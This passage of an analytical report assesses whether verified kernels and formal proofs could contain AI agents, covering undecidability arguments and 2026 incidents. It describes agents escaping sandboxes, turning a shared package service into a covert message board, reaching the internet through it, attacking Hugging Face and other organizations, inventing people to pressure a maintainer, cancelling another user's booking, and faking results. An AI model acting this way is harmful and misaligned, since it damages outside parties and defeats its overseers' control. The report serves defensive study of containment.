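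The research agent's report is an especially hard case because the model would have to predict how the reviewer will respond and what the laboratory will do next, and judge whether A's scientific claims are true. A model that could reliably judge those claims could already do much of the work that the laboratory wants from A.

### What has been built since

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program from the British research funding agency ARIA. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

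ARIA has since cancelled the part of the program that would have developed a "general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow". Ammann reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modeling and proof. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. According to the program's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects that would have controlled physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity.

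These changes are weak evidence about whether world models can work. ARIA (2025) attributed the first change to AI progressing faster than the program's designers had expected. The agency did not announce that anyone had tried to build a general gatekeeper and failed. But it stopped funding work on one, and the program ends in 2027.

The projects that continued have narrower subjects. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Ammann's list of possible applications includes cryptographic software, operating-system kernels, power grids and clinical trials. In most of these areas, engineers can define a good result fairly precisely.

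The list also includes scientific modeling and research planning, which are closer to A's work. For scientific models, Ammann writes that the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistency checker could usefully reject a report whose conclusions contradict its data, but it would still accept a report in which A had invented both to match.

### The argument from undecidability

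*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes a separate argument that no checker could contain a sufficiently intelligent machine, even if people could define harm perfectly. The argument is based on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

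Suppose there were a checker, Harm(R, D), that always gave the right answer about whether program R would harm people when run on input D. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm, which does two things in order:

1. It runs some other program T on an input I.
2. It performs an operation that harms people.

Step 2 happens only if T stops. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops on I, so anyone with the checker could use it to solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can contain it.

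The proof is sound, but it depends on a demanding definition of containment. A strategy must block the machine when it would do harm and "allow it otherwise". Let S be the set of safe programs and C the set that a checker accepts. Containment in this sense requires C = S, but preventing harm requires only that every program in C is also in S. A checker that rejects everything meets that weaker requirement, as does one that accepts only programs with a valid proof of safety. In the version published in 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues claim only that "total containment" is impossible.

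The theorem also concerns predicting harm before a program runs. In HaltHarm, the harm is a single explicit operation, so a monitor could wait for that operation and block it without knowing whether T would stop. Similarly, the kernel in an isolation theorem blocks any attempt by A to read the vault, so it doesn't need to predict whether A will make one. Recognizing a harmful output remains difficult, and Alfonseca and colleagues set that problem aside by assuming that people could define harm exactly.

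CSER, a research center on existential risk in Cambridge, made a related point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Although the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, engineers study particular ones, and some are easy to predict, such as a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER also argued that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. That restriction does not suit the research agent well, because the agent needs to write and run new code. For harms that the kernel can block, though, confining that code to A's partition makes the restriction unnecessary.

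*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argues that people could build aligned models from a finite set of operations with proofs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no method of certifying a general AI can be infallible, complete and fast enough to use. It also argues that no algorithm can determine from a system's present certificate whether the system will stay safe after changing its own code.

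This last problem does not affect an isolation theorem, which also covers whatever A turns itself into inside its partition. In Gumbau Mezquita's terms, a laboratory that refuses every output that lacks a proof gives up completeness, so it will reject some safe outputs.

### What refusal costs

Schneider noticed the same drawback in monitors. A rule that a monitor can't enforce can always be replaced with a stricter one that it can, but the stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids every run.

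How much harmless work is blocked depends on how strict the laboratory is. Tether wrongly blocked few harmless runs, but it allows any action that doesn't break a listed rule. A laboratory that refused everything without a proof would block much more, because some outputs have no specification to prove and the agent will fail to find proofs for others.

Suppose A could produce 1,000 useful outputs a month, of which 300 have a complete specification. If A finds proofs for 82 percent of those, the success rate that Tegmark reported for Dafny, the laboratory accepts 246 outputs and refuses 754. Even if A found every proof, the laboratory would accept only 300. The 300 is invented, but it illustrates why Dickson considers specifications a greater obstacle than proofs.

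For outputs without a specification, the laboratory has to weigh the value of using them against the risk. Suppose a report saves $10,000 of staff time, but a disastrous recommendation would cost $100 million. The laboratory should accept unproved reports only if fewer than one in 10,000 is disastrous. Showing this by testing, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 30,000 reports in a row without a disaster. Even then, the result would be convincing only if A behaves the same way in tests as in real work, which a hostile agent might not do. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same objection to relying on tests.

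Refusal therefore makes sense where one mistake could be catastrophic and the lost outputs are easy to replace. A laboratory might require a proof before A changes the cryptographic software that protects the vault, but accept an ordinary review for a change to the colors on an internal web page.

### Outputs that a checker can fully verify

In some kinds of work, most clearly formal mathematics, an output can be judged by its content alone. If a person states a theorem and a proof checker accepts A's proof of it, the theorem follows from the axioms whatever A's motives were. The person still has to state the right theorem, since a statement with contradictory assumptions is vacuously true.

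Functions with complete specifications are similar. Tegmark describes a small neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm as Python code, and Dafny then proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but it shows how people might use a network's discovery without having to trust the network.

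A laboratory can also use its existing code as a specification, so nobody has to write one separately. If A rewrites a function to make it faster, a proof that the old and new versions always return the same result shows that the rewrite introduced no errors in the results. The method can't detect mistakes already in the old version, and it doesn't apply to new features.

The research agent's work divides roughly as follows:

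| Work | What a checker can verify | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a stated theorem | that the theorem follows from the axioms | whether it is the theorem they wanted |
| Faster version of a function | that it returns the same results | whether the old results were right |
| New function with a complete specification | that it meets the specification | whether the specification is right |
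| New feature without a specification | a few properties, such as not crashing | most of what the feature does |
| Result of an experiment | that the numbers match a trusted record | whether the experiment was sound |
| Explanation or advice | little beyond its format | whether it is true and wise |

No one seems to have published a measurement of how a real research agent's work is spread across these rows. A checker could fully verify a large share of the work of an agent that proves theorems or optimizes numerical code, but probably only a small share for one that chooses experiments and explains results. Those choices and explanations are the outputs most likely to influence what the laboratory does next.

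Better AI could help people write specifications and so increase the verifiable share. But if A writes both the specification and the proof, it can choose a specification that its code already meets. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. How fast people can examine them then limits how much of A's work the laboratory can accept based on a proof.

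## What isolation would have stopped in the incidents of 2026

The value of a verified kernel depends partly on how AI agents fail in practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each published an account of agents that had acted against real organizations during security tests. The gym booking is a fourth case and came from ordinary use. The failures fall into four classes:

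- **Defective enforcement.** The policy forbade something, but a flaw in the enforcing software let the agent do it anyway.
- **Wrong configuration.** The software worked, but someone had set it up to allow what the policy was supposed to forbid.
- **Shared service.** Agents in separate sandboxes used the same service, which let one influence another.
- **Misused access.** The agent used access that people had deliberately given it, for an end that nobody wanted.

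One incident can belong to several classes. None of the three organizations discusses what a verified kernel would have changed, so any claim about that is inferred. For the gym booking, CoSAI makes the judgment itself. The inferences assume that the unproved parts of the machine worked.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its agents got onto the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring.

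METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had intended that these agents not contact each other. But they all used one package service, an internal server for installing software libraries, and they turned it into a message board. OpenAI reports that in May they did this with credentials it had given them, "without exploiting a vulnerability". It rebuilt the service in July, and agents soon set up another board. METR found that the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that they could see traces of what others had installed even before they began writing to each other. Reading from the research agent's code store C could leave traces in the same way.

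A verified kernel could have enforced OpenAI's connections perfectly and still have allowed the message board. Let A₁ and A₂ be two agents and P the package service. The policy has no arrow between the agents, but it must include A₁ → P for requests and P → A₂ for packages. If A₁ leaves a note in P and P later passes it to A₂, the intransitive purge keeps A₁'s action, so the security equation holds. With 1,200 agents connected to P in both directions, the policy contains 2,400 arrows, none of which joins two agents. Each agent can still influence the other 1,199 through P, which allows influence across about 1.4 million ordered pairs of agents.

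The laboratory could remove these chains by giving each agent its own copy of the service, filled in advance by a trusted program that accepts no data back. The kernel theorem would then rule out the message board, even if every copy were full of flaws. If the agents instead shared one service that they could alter, the laboratory would need a separate proof that the service keeps its users apart.

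Green also describes the shared service but puts the events in a different order. In his account, the agents first found flaws in the service that led to the internet, then turned the service into a message board. OpenAI's timeline dates the first message to May 12 and the first internet access through the service to May 26. If OpenAI's dates are right, repairing the flaws would have closed the route to the internet but left the agents able to communicate.

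Agents acted on each other's messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognized that this was unauthorized, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents failing to distrust goals from other agents. A kernel can block a connection between agents, but if it permits the connection, it handles messages the same way regardless of their meaning.

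### The route to the internet

The agents had no direct internet access, but the package service could reach the internet to download libraries. Flaws in the service let the agents send their own requests through it. Enforcement was defective, but the defects were in the service, which ran above the kernel. A verified kernel would have stopped the agents from bypassing the service, but they didn't need to bypass it to reach the internet.

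If the policy contains P → N, it permits the chain A₁ → P → N, which is like the research agent's route to the network through R. To prove that this route was closed, OpenAI would have had to cut P's live connection or verify P itself. It chose to cut the connection, removing the package service from the affected research environment. It also now prohibits high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive Internet access", which rules out chains such as A₁ → P → N as well as the direct flow A₁ → N.

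The sandboxes also failed. On July 9, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI doesn't say in its account of that day whether a software flaw or a setting was responsible. On July 19, agents used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to leave the container around the package service and take over the machine it ran on. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster. A verified kernel is meant to prevent such failures, and would probably have prevented the July 19 escape because the flaw was in the kernel.

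Isolation would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Agents had already reached an outside website through the package service on July 8, before any of them controlled the surrounding virtual machine. One agent later gained control of the virtual machine and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It reached the internet only by exploiting the package service. OpenAI also says that the events of July 19 played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

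Once the agents were online, OpenAI's kernel did not affect what they could do. They used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own software. They also took over a customer's application at Modal, a company that rents out computing, and used it as a base. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The isolation around that application protected Modal and its other customers, but the application could still connect to the internet, so the agents could use it to attack someone else.

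In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software company, argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. This is a vendor's opinion, but it is plausible for the network route. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its coding product reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99 percent, though this does not guarantee the same result for the next model.

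### An internet connection left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting one organization. In the most serious incident, Claude models in four runs obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

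Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments. The environments were misconfigured, so the models didn't have to defeat any isolation software to get online.

With the correct policy, either a verified kernel or an ordinary firewall would have stopped all three incidents, since the models went through an open path. With the mistaken policy, a verified kernel would have let them through, and its proof would still have been valid. The outcome depended on whether anyone compared the actual configuration with the intended one. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

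On seL4, a solver could check the written description of the capabilities for any chain of connections from the agent to the internet. Someone would still have to specify that no such chain should exist, and Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of whether one should.

The models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and the malicious software package it published ran on 15 real systems. The newest model, an internal one, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't show that newer models are safer. A laboratory also could not have counted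 on the newest model to stop.

### Internet access that AISI had switched on

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and show what they were capable of. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. As with the research agent's patch, the harm depended on a person with the power to merge the code.

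AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. AISI's policy allowed internet access, so a verified kernel enforcing it would have allowed all 19 actions. The kernel would have protected AISI's other systems, but no agent attacked them.

CoSAI nevertheless calls the attack on the software project a containment failure because the agent reached systems it should not have been able to reach. In a containment failure, an agent gets beyond what the policy allows, whereas in an authority failure it does something unauthorized while staying within the policy. AISI and CoSAI seem to be judging the same events by different policies. Under the policy AISI had set, this was an authority failure, and nothing that an isolation proof covers failed. But AISI now says that testers must actively justify internet access, which suggests that its policy was too broad. Judged by a narrower policy,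 the agents did reach too far.

If AISI had allowed connections only to approved download sites, it would have blocked some of the actions, such as the agent's messages to people through a file-transfer service. But the attempt to insert malicious code took place on GitHub, which might well have been on the approved list because developers download software there as well as publish it. Allowing downloads from GitHub but not posts would require a checker that can distinguish between them, which the kernel's flow policy cannot do.

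GitHub was another service the agents shared. One agent left public messages there offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Giving each agent its own package service would not have prevented this, because the agents met through GitHub, which belonged to another company.

### The gym booking

The gym's customer had given an AI assistant access to the booking system. According to CoSAI, the system did not check whether users were cancelling their own reservations. The assistant noticed this, tried cancelling the reservation of the first person on the waiting list, and found that it worked. CoSAI classes this as a failure of authority and says that "no isolation boundary would have stopped it". This seems right, because the cancellation went over the same connection that the assistant needed to make bookings.

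Formal methods could still have helped, because the missing check is a boundary rule. If owner(*b*) is the person who made booking *b*, the rule is:

Allow user *u* to cancel *b* only if owner(*b*) = *u*.

A program can decide this from the request and the gym's records. The gym's server is the natural place to do so because it holds the record of owners. A framework like Moon and Varshney's could enforce the same rule on the assistant's side if it had reliable data on who owned each booking. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition, not just to a connection. The gym's omission also counts as defective enforcement, though the defect was in the gym's software, not in anything that isolated the assistant.

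AISI's case is harder to handle this way. The server can look up who owns a booking, but GitHub could not have learned from any record that several new accounts belonged to one agent, or that the agent's explanation of a code change was false.

### Ordinary containers and virtual machines

Several tests and incidents in 2026 showed that capable agents can escape ordinary containers and virtual machines. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tested an OpenAI model and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many places to attack.

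The weakness of ordinary products in the tests favors verified kernels, because they are much smaller and have a proof for most of their code. But the tests did not measure how strong a verified kernel is. A virtual machine on seL4 would still need software above the kernel to imitate devices such as a display, and Trail of Bits names the display as one of the features that give an attacker more to exploit.

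Many escapes also have causes that a kernel proof does not address. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes a benchmark by the University of Oxford and AISI with 18 ways out of a container. Every successful escape used a known misconfiguration or a published flaw, and no model solved the scenarios that required attacking the kernel. The models worked under fixed limits, however, and OpenAI's agents did exploit a kernel flaw in July. Still, a laboratory that replaced Linux with seL4 but kept its misconfigurations would remain vulnerable to the easier escapes.

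CoSAI reports another test in which some models found a gap in a specially hardened sandbox. They then reached the rest of the internet through the one permitted network connection, which led to the service that runs the model. A verified kernel might have removed the gap but would have kept the connection, because an agent whose model runs elsewhere cannot work without it. The problem recurred at OpenAI in September. Green writes that the company paused training of its latest model after an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

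### The failures compared

| Failure | Class | Effect of a proved kernel with a correct policy (inferred, except for the gym) | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents set up a message board | shared service | excluded if each agent had its own package service, otherwise allowed | whether the agents shared a service they could alter |
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet | defective enforcement above the kernel | excluded only without a live connection from the package service | whether the service could reach the internet |
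| OpenAI's agents took over machines beneath their sandboxes or the package service | defective enforcement | probably excluded where the flaw was in the kernel | whether the proof covered the code that failed |
| Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | defective enforcement at Hugging Face, exposed credentials | not affected once the agents were online | whether the agents could get online |
| Anthropic's models attacked three organizations | wrong configuration | excluded, as with an ordinary firewall | whether the configuration matched the intended policy |
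| AISI's agents targeted real people and projects | misused access, shared service | allowed | AISI had permitted internet access |
| An assistant cancelled a stranger's booking | misused access, defective enforcement at the gym | allowed, as CoSAI judges | whether the booking system checked ownership |

The takeover of OpenAI's machines is the only incident that clearly depended on the quality of the isolation software. A verified kernel could also have prevented other incidents, but that would have depended mostly on setting the correct policy.

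The proof would still have been useful. OpenAI's agents searched persistently for any way out, and the package service was an easy one. If OpenAI had closed it, the agents would probably have put more effort into the virtual machine and the Linux kernel, both of which they defeated anyway. Kernel flaws may decide few incidents now partly because agents have easier routes, so the proof should matter more as laboratories close those routes.

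### How much a few published cases can support

The table does not show what share of AI failures isolation would prevent, partly because the share depends on whether one counts incidents or agents. The Hugging Face breach is one of four incidents, but its 700 attacking agents outnumber the agents in the other three combined.

The published rates are also hard to combine. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, while Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI had given every agent internet access and a hard target, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access. Within AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol contained such actions. AISI's runs were not independent trials, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and later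 agents reused what an earlier one had left.

Four cases would be too few to reliably include every common kind of failure, even if they were a random sample. A kind that made up half of all incidents would be missing from four random cases about 6 percent of the time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents. A random sample of that size would miss a kind that made up a tenth of all incidents only about 1 percent of the time. But these 44 aren't random either, because they include only incidents that someone noticed and that METR could learn about.

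How people noticed the incidents affects which classes appear in the published record. OpenAI opened its first security incident after the agents' traffic had made the package service unavailable. Anthropic found its cases through a search prompted by another company's disclosure, and the two affected organizations it had managed to reach had not detected anything. Break-ins involve stolen data, odd traffic and victims who may complain. A false safety report that everyone believed would leave much less evidence, so misused access is probably more common than the record suggests. METR's 44 incidents do, however, include agents that faked results.

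Three of the four cases also come from tests in which developers had switched off some safeguards and asked the models to break into systems. Such tests can show what agents are able to do, but not how often an agent that writes software for a laboratory would do it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's alert *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* says OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern".

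Outsiders can check only part of what the companies say. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens calls the accounts plausible but says the public cannot tell whether anything is missing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best independent evidence, but its three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls often unreliable, and did not examine the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The evidence about the one failure in which the kernel clearly mattered therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's report, though OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.
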